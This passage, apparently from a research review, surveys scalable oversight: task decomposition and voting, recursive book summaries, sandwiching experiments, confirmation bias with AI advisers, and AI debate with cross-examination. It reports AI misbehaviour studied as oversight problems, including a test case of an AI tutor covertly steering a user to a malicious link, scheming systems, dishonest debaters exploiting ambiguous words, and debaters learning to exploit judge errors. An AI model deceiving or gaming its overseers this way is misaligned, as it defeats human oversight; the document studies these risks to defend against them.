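For p = 0.98 and k = 3, this allows about 8.5 mistakes in a million. The model's actual error rate was below 2%, and the system completed the whole puzzle without a mistake. Every copy received the strategy in its instructions, so the experiment tested how reliably models can carry out a known split, not whether they can find a good one.

Voting removes only the errors that copies make independently. Suppose that half of the 2% error rate comes from questions on which every copy makes the same mistake, perhaps because a table has a misleading label. Three votes would then raise the chance that all 20 answers are right to about 81%, and a thousand votes wouldn't raise it above 82%. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a general formula. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of N votes, the votes are worth

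N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6, and no number of votes is worth more than 3.3. Telling the copies to use different reasoning strategies did not fix this on competition mathematics.

Even different models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so the problem may grow as models improve. Choosing models that differ from one another helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language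 Models* (2026) reports fewer wrong majority answers from such groups on all ten benchmarks, though the largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions.

Meyerson and colleagues also had to deal with shared errors. On some moves, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict. The system reduced these errors by discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted, since those tended to come from confused reasoning. This filter might not catch a confident misreading of a misleading table, because the answer could be short and well formatted.

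### OpenAI's book summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known early test of decomposition with human raters. The team at OpenAI wanted to train a model to summarise novels. A rater needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it. The team instead devised smaller tasks, each of which took less than a fiftieth of that time.

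A program cut each book into about 200 pieces. The model, a version of GPT-3 that could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, summarised each piece. It then summarised groups of those summaries, usually 10 to 13 at a time, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. At each level, people wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts, and the team trained the model on both. Raters judged each summary only against the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other summaries.

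For the final test, the team chose the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the model could not have seen in training. Two people read each book, summarized it, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and more than 15% received a 5. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too, but on average they were much better than the model's.

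Whole-book summaries also scored lower than any of the smaller tasks, because mistakes from each level carried upwards. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. A rater one level up would see a proposal in the text to be summarised, and could reasonably mark down a summary that left it out. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that letting raters consult the original book might have helped.

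Many of the summaries read like lists of events. Training at every level of the tree did no better than training on only the first part of it, and the last model the team trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before. The team could not fully explain why. One possible cause is that raters agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so poor summaries at the bottom also weakened the supervision higher up.

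Later models can read a novel in one go, so they don't need the tree to summarise it. The tree still helps people check the summary, because they can trace any statement they doubt through the lower summaries to the original passage instead of spending 12 hours reading the whole novel.

### Newer experiments

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested decomposition on several kinds of question. The model GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine sub-questions on average and answered them. It sent the ones it was less than 80% confident about, about a fifth of the total, to people recruited online, and then combined all the answers. The comparison below covers questions on which the model had been least confident, and uses the majority answer of the people who attempted each one.

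| Type of question | People without help | With sub-questions |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and combining facts | 45% | 55% |
| Understanding a long story | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 50% | 8.3% |
| Spotting a deceptive AI (three sets) | 17%, 57% and 100% | 0% on all three |

The science result comes from only 12 questions, and each deception set had at most ten. Sub-questions produced no overall gain, as individual participants were right about 26% of the time with them and 28% without. Human supervision also contributed little to the improvement on stories, because the model passed almost none of the story sub-questions to people.

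The reasons for the failures are more informative than the percentages. In one deception question, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model split the conversation into ten sub-questions about topics such as weeds, plants and keeping cats away, but none was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. On some of the science questions, the model answered every sub-question with at least 90% confidence, asked people nothing and reached the wrong conclusion.

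Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to ask about the assistant's behaviour when the task is to detect deception. This would probably have helped with the gardening conversation, but someone has to know in advance what kind of problem to look for, which is harder when the problem is new.

### Judgements that depend on the whole

The main objection to decomposition, which Wu and colleagues raised about their own method, is that some judgements can't be made one part at a time. Resentment between two characters in a novel may build up through details too small for any chapter summary, and a clue in a mystery may seem unimportant until the last page. Similarly, if one chapter of a report uses "the centre" for a larger area than another does, both chapters can be accurate and a comparison between them still wrong.

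Choosing the sub-questions may also require the expertise that the overseer lacks. An economist would almost automatically ask about roads without buses, but the councillor might not think to, and she would have no way to notice that the question was missing.

Christiano and colleagues reply that even a poor split works if the sub-answers help at all, because a team of ten copies that does 10% better than one copy still gives the model something to learn from. The copies can work one after another, so later questions can build on earlier answers. The finished model learns to answer the original question directly, and may do so by considering the problem as a whole instead of following the tree of sub-questions. Christiano and colleagues point out that human organisations often achieve far more than any individual in them, despite office politics and conflicting interests that copies of a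 model needn't have.

This is a good answer to the complaint that splitting a problem is inefficient, but it is less convincing about missing questions. If the people who produce the training answers never ask about roads without buses, training a model to predict those answers doesn't reward it for considering such roads, even if it reads the whole report at once. Sub-answers also don't always help, and on Xu and colleagues' science questions, people did much better without them. That experiment shows that a bad split can be worse than none, but it doesn't refute iterated amplification, because it involved one round of questions, participants without specialist knowledge and no training.

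Keeping the questions apart can also be useful. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) had a model answer each sub-question without seeing the others or the original question, so that a misleading hint in the original would have less influence. But the same isolation produced the mistaken marriage proposal, so how much context to give each copy is a trade-off.

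When the overseer lacks expertise, the model can sometimes choose the questions. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) had a model turn a vague request for a website into a tree of small multiple-choice and ranking questions, which users could also answer with "don't know" or "don't care". With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the resulting specification met 55.4% of the user's requirements, compared with 35.9% after an ordinary conversation. But a Gemini coding tool that asked no questions scored 46.4%, so the ordinary conversation was a weak baseline. Most of the evidence comes from 37 test cases with simulated users.

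The method suits this task because users know best what they want from a website. But if the question is whether the model's own work is sound, letting the model choose the sub-questions also lets it determine which faults the overseer looks for.

### Tasks with no crisp standard of success

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute examine the cases where decomposition is most needed. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. The researchers are most concerned about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is "systematically flawed".

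Bowkis and colleagues' main example is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that a new AI system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). AI agents might do much of the research behind it. One sub-question might be how much an experiment on a small test model reveals about the new system. This is narrower than the original question, but experts could still disagree about the answer. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes splitting a task again whenever its result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify. But the safety assessment example suggests that some questions will remain matters of judgement however many times people split them.

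Combining the answers is a further problem. Suppose that ten research papers each double the odds that a system is not scheming. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers would bring the chance of scheming down to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false and makes the papers worthless, the chance of scheming is about 5%, roughly fifty times as high. This is so even though every paper may have been accurate about its own experiment. The councillor faced a simple version of this problem when the pollution estimate turned out to depend on the traffic counts, but the connections between hundreds of papers would be much harder to find.

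Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing oversight methods, including iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate, have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers that depend on each other. Using fewer papers would simplify the connections between answers, but people would have to trust the agent that selected the papers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent design a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found, so that people have less to check and combine.

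They still think decomposition is useful wherever people can judge the sub-questions more reliably than the original question. It is unknown whether this holds for AI safety research. They suggest testing it by giving non-experts tasks that specialists can already judge, and measuring how much each oversight method improves the non-experts' answers.

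## Non-experts questioning an unreliable assistant

Sandwiching, an experimental design that the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, gives non-experts a task that experts can already judge. The model sits between the two groups because it is better at the task than the non-experts but worse than the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of it using the oversight method that researchers want to test, and they may not ask the experts for help or read anything the experts have written. Once the non-experts think they have succeeded, the experts score the result. For example, tenants might use a chatbot to work out whether their leases let the landlord keep a deposit, and housing lawyers would then score their conclusions.

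Like anyone supervising a model that surpasses every expert, the tenants have a capable adviser and no sure way to tell when it is wrong. But the lawyers can identify its mistakes afterwards, so researchers can find out which methods fail before anybody has to rely on them. Bowman and colleagues hope that such experiments will eventually produce methods that work at the first attempt, with no experts to check the result. Success with the tenants wouldn't prove that a method can work without that check, because a chatbot that knows more than a tenant may be much easier to supervise than one that knows more than every lawyer.

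### The first test

Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment in 2022, in a simplified form. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and published answer keys replaced the experts.

Each question had four answer choices. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of school to professional level exams in subjects such as law and sociology. The others came from QuALITY, a reading test based on texts of about 5,000 words. Reading one of these texts takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five minutes.

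The team hired ten people, five for each test. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 alone. The team excluded the best performer on each test because these two scored so well alone (84% and 89%) that the model could do little to help them. This left four people per test.

The assistant was a language model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. Participants could ask it anything, and they chose how much of the question to show it. They could also reset the conversation, which was useful because the model tended to stick to its earlier mistakes. After answering each question, participants stated how confident they were and then saw the correct answer. Seeing the correct answers helped them learn which tactics worked, but it made the task easier than real oversight, where nobody reveals the answer.

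| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined answer of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than either people alone or the model alone, by about ten points in the closest comparison, but still fell well short of the experts.

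### Useful questions and confident mistakes

On the exam questions, participants found it helpful to ask for facts and definitions before asking for an answer. One question was about which legal term described a restriction in a property deed. A participant asked the assistant to define several of the terms, then asked which one fitted, then reset the conversation and asked the whole question. Another participant noted that starting with facts made it harder for the assistant to plant a false answer in their mind.

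Participants also turned each option into a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation between questions, to see if the replies were consistent. They learned to trust the model's facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. The model usually accepted their corrections, even when the participant had misunderstood.

On the reading test, it was most useful to ask the assistant for a quotation, because participants could search the text for it. They could also search for unusual words in a paraphrase. These checks mattered because some replies were useless. When one participant asked whether a character in a science-fiction story ever gets mugged, the assistant said yes and then described how he captured a space pirate.

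These tactics did not always work. One exam question asked which leadership style had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. The correct answer was authoritarian. A participant asked about two of the styles in separate true-or-false questions. The assistant said in one reply that hands-off leadership had produced the least work, and in the other that authoritarian leadership had been least effective. The replies contradicted each other about the worst style, but both wrongly favoured democratic leadership, in which leaders share decisions with the group, and the participant chose that answer.

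Access to the assistant raised participants' average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%, somewhat above their 75% accuracy. Combining the four participants' answers in a vote weighted by confidence increased the overconfidence. The vote assigned 99% confidence to its answers on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but about 16 of those 84 answers were wrong, out of 22 wrong answers in total. The calculation treats the participants' answers as independent, even though all four had questioned the same model.

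### How much the questioning contributed

People could have gained much of this accuracy without questioning the assistant well. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the exam questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest. In their reanalysis of the 2022 conversations, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a second set of data from the same experimenters, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Hard questions probably prompted more messages, so long conversations did not necessarily cause the mistakes. But we would expect this pattern if people mainly turned to the assistant when they didn't know the answer.

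A rough calculation shows how far this strategy could go. Suppose that participants know a share k of the answers and guess the rest from four options. Their accuracy alone is

k + (1 − k) × 0.25

This matches the observed 57.2% if k is about 43%. Suppose they then accept the assistant's answer to the other 57% of the questions, and that it is right on 57.2% of those, as it was overall. Their accuracy becomes

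0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

The observed figure was 75.4%. The assistant was probably less reliable on questions that people found hard, and good questioning may have partly compensated for this, but the result can be explained without it. The same calculation for the reading test gives 72%, below the observed 76.8%. Participants in that test could check replies against the text, so it is more plausible that their questions helped.

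### Two tests on unfamiliar subjects

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies on subjects that few participants would know: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers.

Recchia and colleagues compared their methods with open consultancy, in which an AI adviser defends the answer it would choose itself. If that answer is right 75% of the time, a judge who always agrees is also right 75% of the time. This makes open consultancy a harder baseline to beat than ordinary consultancy, in which experimenters tell the adviser which answer to defend and assign the wrong one half the time, so a judge who always agrees is right only 50% of the time. An earlier experiment that Recchia and colleagues cite found that judges in ordinary consultancy agreed more often with stronger advisers and so became less accurate.

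In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5. When asked directly, the model got three of each person's four questions right. Participants knew it was usually but not always right, and they received instructions based on the tactics from 2022. They gave a first answer alone, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. Half of them also read two arguments written by the model, one for each possible answer, before questioning it.

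Participants' accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's direct answers. Those who had read both arguments scored 73%, and the others 69%. The planned tests found no reliable overall benefit from the arguments, but in a further analysis, people who had read them were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. They also moved less towards the model's answer in general. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds they gave that answer by about 3, compared with about 5 for the others.

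Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they caught the model in a contradiction or pieced together the answer from several replies. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably not work against a model skilled at deception.

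The researchers also had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's questioning on 72 similar questions. The best imitation raised accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. The participant it imitated had held unusually long conversations, which probably gave the model more chances to correct itself. Questioning can therefore improve a model's answers even if the questioner is no better than the model at judging them.

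The second study gave people more time and outside sources. It recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer and explanation from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of suggested research questions, written by GPT-4, for checking its answer. For a translation into Lojban, for example, the list included a question about the exact meanings of the two words that distinguished the options, which were "cry" and "scream".

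The group with these research questions scored 73% and the group without them scored 74%. The guided group did significantly worse in the first wave of participants, but the groups did not differ significantly in the second, when participants had clearer instructions and earned $15 for each correct answer. One likely reason for the poor results is the quality of the model's questions, since experts thought only about 40% of them would point a non-expert in a useful direction. Guided participants also became less confident in GPT-4's answer than the other group did when it was right, but not when it was wrong.

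Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, and the best two scored higher than all 106 people in the main study. This group is too small to show that people are better off without an adviser, but its results suggest that the adviser's answers added little.

### How beliefs shape questions and answers

Participants in the second study became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. A wrong explanation usually contains several true statements, and someone who confirms these may trust the conclusion more, even though the mistake is elsewhere.

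Hiding the model's answer may not prevent this. An evaluator deciding whether a model is trustworthy can guess that it would answer yes, and may already be inclined to agree because the model is good at everything else.

Beliefs also affect the questions people ask. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) studied search queries that lean towards one answer, such as "caffeine health risks". According to Tulane University's *The silent force behind online echo chambers?*, ChatGPT's replies often mentioned opposing views briefly, but users still ended up believing more strongly in the answer their query leaned towards. Encouraging people to consider other perspectives had little effect. Making the search tool return a broader range of results, even for narrow queries, worked better.

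*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) showed that a chatbot can mislead people in this way even if everything it tells them is true. In the study, 557 people tried to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. After each guess, a chatbot gave another example that was supposed to help. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people in such tasks guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". When the chatbot had no special instructions about which examples to choose, 5.9% of participants found the rule, and participants' average confidence rose by 5.4 points. When the chatbot instead used a list of random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points.

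Suppose the true rule is "any even numbers", and the chatbot responds to the guess "up by two" with 8, 10, 12. These numbers fit both rules, but they are more likely to come up if the guess is right. A perfectly rational person who thinks the chatbot chose them independently of the guess should therefore become more confident in it. Batista and Griffiths proved that, averaged over many such people, these examples bring belief no closer to the truth. The number game is artificial, and participants stated guesses rather than asking questions, but a person who asks an assistant to support a wrong answer could become more confident in it in the same way.

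This makes one of the 2022 tactics risky. Some participants asked questions that took a fact for granted, such as why a character was not at a party, to make the model look for details. They recommended doing this only with facts they had already confirmed. If the character had been at the party, the model might have invented an explanation for the absence, which would have given the participant another reason to believe the mistake.

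### When questioning adds accuracy

Suppose that a model's direct answer is right with probability m. After questioning it, a person corrects a wrong answer with probability c and abandons a right one with probability d. Their final accuracy is

m × (1 − d) + (1 − m) × c

This is higher than m only if

c / d > m / (1 − m)

A person who can't tell good replies from bad is as likely to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one, so questioning lowers accuracy whenever the model is right more than half the time. If the model is right 75% of the time, questioning raises accuracy only when the person is more than three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one.

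In the first of the 2025 studies, participants corrected 72 of 192 wrong answers, or 38%. Their overall accuracy implies that they failed to accept about 18% of the right ones, so the first rate was roughly twice the second. They could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but not well enough to be more accurate than the model. To beat a model that is right 90% of the time, the first rate would have to be more than nine times the second.

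However, accuracy isn't always the best measure of oversight. If a wrong answer could injure somebody and a right one can safely wait for a second opinion, it may be worth rejecting 18% of the right answers to catch 38% of the wrong ones. The calculation also treats each answer separately, so it doesn't count what an overseer learns about the model's general weaknesses.

### What is left of the 2022 result

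Models have since become much better at the exam questions. There's AI For That's *MMLU*, a page that tracks scores on the test, lists OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 90.2% in April 2025. That is about what Bowman and colleagues estimated for experts, and far above the 75.4% that their participants reached with help. Such a model probably knows almost everything that an ordinary participant knows, so participants would gain little by answering the familiar questions themselves. Most people would now do best on this test by copying the model's answers. The reading result may hold up better, because checking a quotation doesn't require knowing more than the model.

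People can still help where a model is unsure. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared people with an AI fact-checker on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the fact-checker was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority answer of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

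Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people also saw the fact-checker's search results and quotations, but not its verdict. When the verdict was wrong, showing it to people with its reasoning led them to make more mistakes. This fits the 2025 finding that people struggle to set aside an answer they have seen. The quotations stopped helping as people became more practised at the task. The arrangement also relies on the fact-checker being unsure when it is wrong, because people never review the sentences it is confidently wrong about.

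Questioning may do more than help people choose between answers. In *Interactive Monitoring*, Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that questioning AI agents about their observed actions led the agents to complete fewer unwanted side goals.

Sandwiching remains useful, but suitable tasks are becoming harder to find. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that models now take only months to master tests that the test designers expected to stay difficult for years. Once a model matches the experts, they can no longer reliably mark its work. One solution is to choose tasks that depend on information only the user has. Zhou and colleagues' website experiment was a sandwiching experiment of this kind, in which an expert evaluation measured how closely the model's specification matched what non-expert users wanted.

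## Judges questioning AIs that argue opposite sides

Someone who questions a single AI adviser has to notice its mistakes without help. In a debate, a second AI argues for the opposite answer and has a reason to point out the first one's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

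### How a debate works

1. Two AIs, usually copies of the same model, receive a question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, in which they defend their own answer or attack the other one.
4. A judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner earns a reward and the loser an equal penalty, and developers train both on the results.

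After training, developers can skip the debate and use the model's answer. In the 2018 version the judge only reads, but in many later experiments the judge can also ask questions.

Suppose a woman is going to a concert that ends at 10 p.m. on 12 September, and wants to know if she can catch a ferry home. One AI tells her there is a boat at 10:45, and the other says the last boat leaves at 9:30. The timetable is 40 pages long, and both AIs can quote from it. She asks the first AI on which dates the 10:45 boat runs. If it gives the true answer, June to August, it loses the argument. If it claims the boat also runs in September, the other AI can quote the line with the dates, and she can check it in a few seconds. A single adviser could have told her the same lie, and nobody would have pointed her to that line.

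Debate rests on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a story, and an opponent can refute it by showing that one part is false. If this is right, telling the truth is the best way to win, even before a judge who knows much less than the debaters. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as one to test by experiment, since it could be true in some settings and false in others.

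Debates can be short because they follow only one line of argument. In an example from the 2018 paper, one AI recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the passport was the strongest objection to Bali and the reply answers it, the judge can choose Bali without comparing beaches, weather and flights. This reasoning only works if the debaters can find the weakest point in each other's case.

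In the paper's one experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. Two AIs arguing for different digits took turns revealing the pixels. They could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them. With six pixels, the debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Early experiments with people

In 2019 a team at OpenAI had people act as debaters and judges on tricky physics questions. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports that debates did not work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour and could interact with the debaters. Short debates of one or two turns also failed to help people in 2022 experiments with the long reading passages that Bowman's team had used.

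Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success with the same kind of passage in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The judge could not see the text, but the debaters could quote from it. The judge could also question them and express low confidence when the debate wasn't useful. Judges did better this way than when they questioned a single adviser, a setup called consultancy. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates helped weaker judges more when the debaters were stronger models, and their human judges reached up to 88% accuracy. Kenton and colleagues then tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for an answer directly.

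In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) describe all three designs as interactive. But judges could question the single adviser too, so their questions can't explain why debate beat consultancy. The quotations from a hidden text are a more likely reason. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) similarly found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

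### COVID-19 claims and judges with strong beliefs

Most people don't have strong opinions about the plot of an obscure short story, but Rahman and colleagues wanted to know if debate still works when the judge already has a view. They selected 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles, including one that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. From 650 candidates, they recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics.

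In each session, a participant marked one claim as true or false and then took part in either a debate or a consultancy. Both had three rounds, and participants could ask questions. The debaters and the consultant were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources. The consultant argued for an assigned answer, which was right about half the time. After the last round, the participant gave a final verdict. There were 448 sessions of each kind, lasting about 11 minutes on average.

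| Participants | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptics | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |
| Everyone | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both people with mainstream beliefs and sceptics. People with mainstream beliefs were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, mainly because consultancy made them less accurate. They abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates. For sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy was only 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. People were overconfident after both, but less so after debate.

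The study's detailed results make it possible to estimate how often a consultant would have to be right to match debate. Participants finished with the right answer in about 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for it, and in about 37% when the consultant argued against it. If the consultant is right with probability m, participants' accuracy is

0.84 × m + 0.37 × (1 − m)

This equals debate's 70.1% when m is about 0.70. A single adviser that is right more than 70% of the time would do better than these debates, assuming people respond to it the same way. Debate is more attractive when nobody knows how often the adviser is right, or when the adviser might be choosing its answers to mislead.

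Participants could question either debater in every debate, so the study doesn't show how much the questions helped. All the participants lived in the United States and spoke English. Each judged several claims, so earlier sessions may have affected how they approached later ones.

### People and AI judges compared

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, tested less familiar topics. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. One true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false statement paired with it was that the country paid for exploratory research and then lost interest. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed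 will probably choose the false statement.

The researchers first asked 507 people about their general beliefs and made sure that about half in each condition were mistaken. Participants then chose one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The debates were already finished, so these judges could not ask the debaters questions.

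People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the debate group and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy group. When the final question was about a related statement instead of the one debated, accuracy was 58.4%, which was not reliably above chance. Combining people's votes after a debate, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

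This is encouraging but not strong evidence that debate is better than consultancy. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 92 people and the consultancy group about 80. With groups this small, a nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started below 50%, so its accuracy would have tended to rise if some people had just guessed again.

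The researchers had to create beliefs for the AI judges, so in one set of tests they instructed each model to hold either the correct or the mistaken general view. In another set, the models judged without such instructions. Asterisks mark changes that are unlikely to be due to chance.

| AI judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% to 90.4%* | 51.5% to 52.5% |
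| GPT-4o | 86.4% to 84.9% | 53.8% to 60.9%* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% to 91.3% | 50.3% to 60.1%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% to 96.0% | 52.5% to 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% to 79.0% | 52.3% to 50.8% |

Three of the five models improved significantly in one of the two settings, so the paper's title is too sweeping. Small open models did worse. Without an assigned belief, debate lowered Gemma-3-4B's accuracy from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

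The debates often strengthened whatever view a model started with. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 assigned the mistaken belief, and rose slightly among those assigned the correct one. But the models had instructions both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its view may have been following the first instruction rather than misjudging the arguments.

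The tests without assigned beliefs avoid this problem, but there the models already got most of the answers right, which left little room for improvement. The statements were also simple facts that the researchers wrote themselves and did not have experts check. A debate about a long safety report could go quite differently for both kinds of judge.

### AI judges as stand-ins for people

People can't judge every debate needed to train a model, so Irving and colleagues expected a reward model to do most of the judging. They suggested testing the reward model by showing the same debates to it and to people.

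On average accuracy, some AI judges look good enough. In the COVID-19 study, copies of GPT-4o that imitated the participants' backgrounds and beliefs scored 78.5% after debates, compared with 70.1% for people. Without these personas, GPT-4o scored 69.8%. But the judges with personas agreed with the people they imitated on only 66.1% of verdicts. If the two groups' mistakes had been completely unrelated, they would still have agreed on about

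0.701 × 0.785 + 0.299 × 0.215 ≈ 61%

The AI judges were more accurate than the people, but poor at predicting what the people would decide. This may not matter on questions with known answers, but it matters more when the answer depends partly on people's values, or when developers cite experiments with people as evidence that a training method is safe.

The October 2026 results show that debate can change a person's verdict and a model's verdict in opposite directions. Evidence that debate helps human judges therefore doesn't justify training with an AI judge, and a failure with AI judges is weak evidence that debate would fail with people. A developer who wants to replace human judges with AI judges would have to compare their verdicts on each debate, including debates where a good argument corrected the human judge.

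The comparison also has to continue during training, since debaters learn what persuades their judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that training debaters can make judges more accurate. According to a review in the October 2026 paper, a more recent experiment with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In another, debate training led to less of this exploitation than ordinary training on AI feedback. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, list reliable human input, or a reliable simulation of it, among the assumptions a developer would need to defend.

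### Cross-examination

The OpenAI team's physics debates show why a good question may not be enough. A dishonest debater could ignore it, pretend not to understand it or reply with another question. Judges struggled to track which questions were still unanswered. The team tried a stricter format, in which each round focused on one disputed claim from the round before, but debaters then exploited ambiguous words instead.

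One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg's displacement" could mean the space below the waterline taken up by the ice alone, or by the ice and the air together. The ice does take up more of that space after it sinks, but the air no longer takes up any, so the total need not increase. The debater could use the first meaning to defend the claim that displacement increases, and the second to defend the claim that the water spills over.

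Barnes and colleagues solved this with cross-examination. The honest debater questions a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument has since come under attack, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. In this example, the honest debater asks whether "displacement" includes the air. If the copy says no, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says yes, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

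Saving copies of an AI is easy, but experiments with human debaters needed a substitute. One proposal was to keep one member of each two-person team outside the room. If a debater seemed to have changed the meaning of a word, the absent partner would have to answer the same question without knowing how the debate had gone.

Cross-examination takes place outside the main debate, so the judge sees only the exchanges that a debater chooses to quote. It works well against an opponent who knows where their argument is weak and wants to hide it. Questioning a copy of the opponent is less useful when the opponent doesn't know where the weakness is.

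### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

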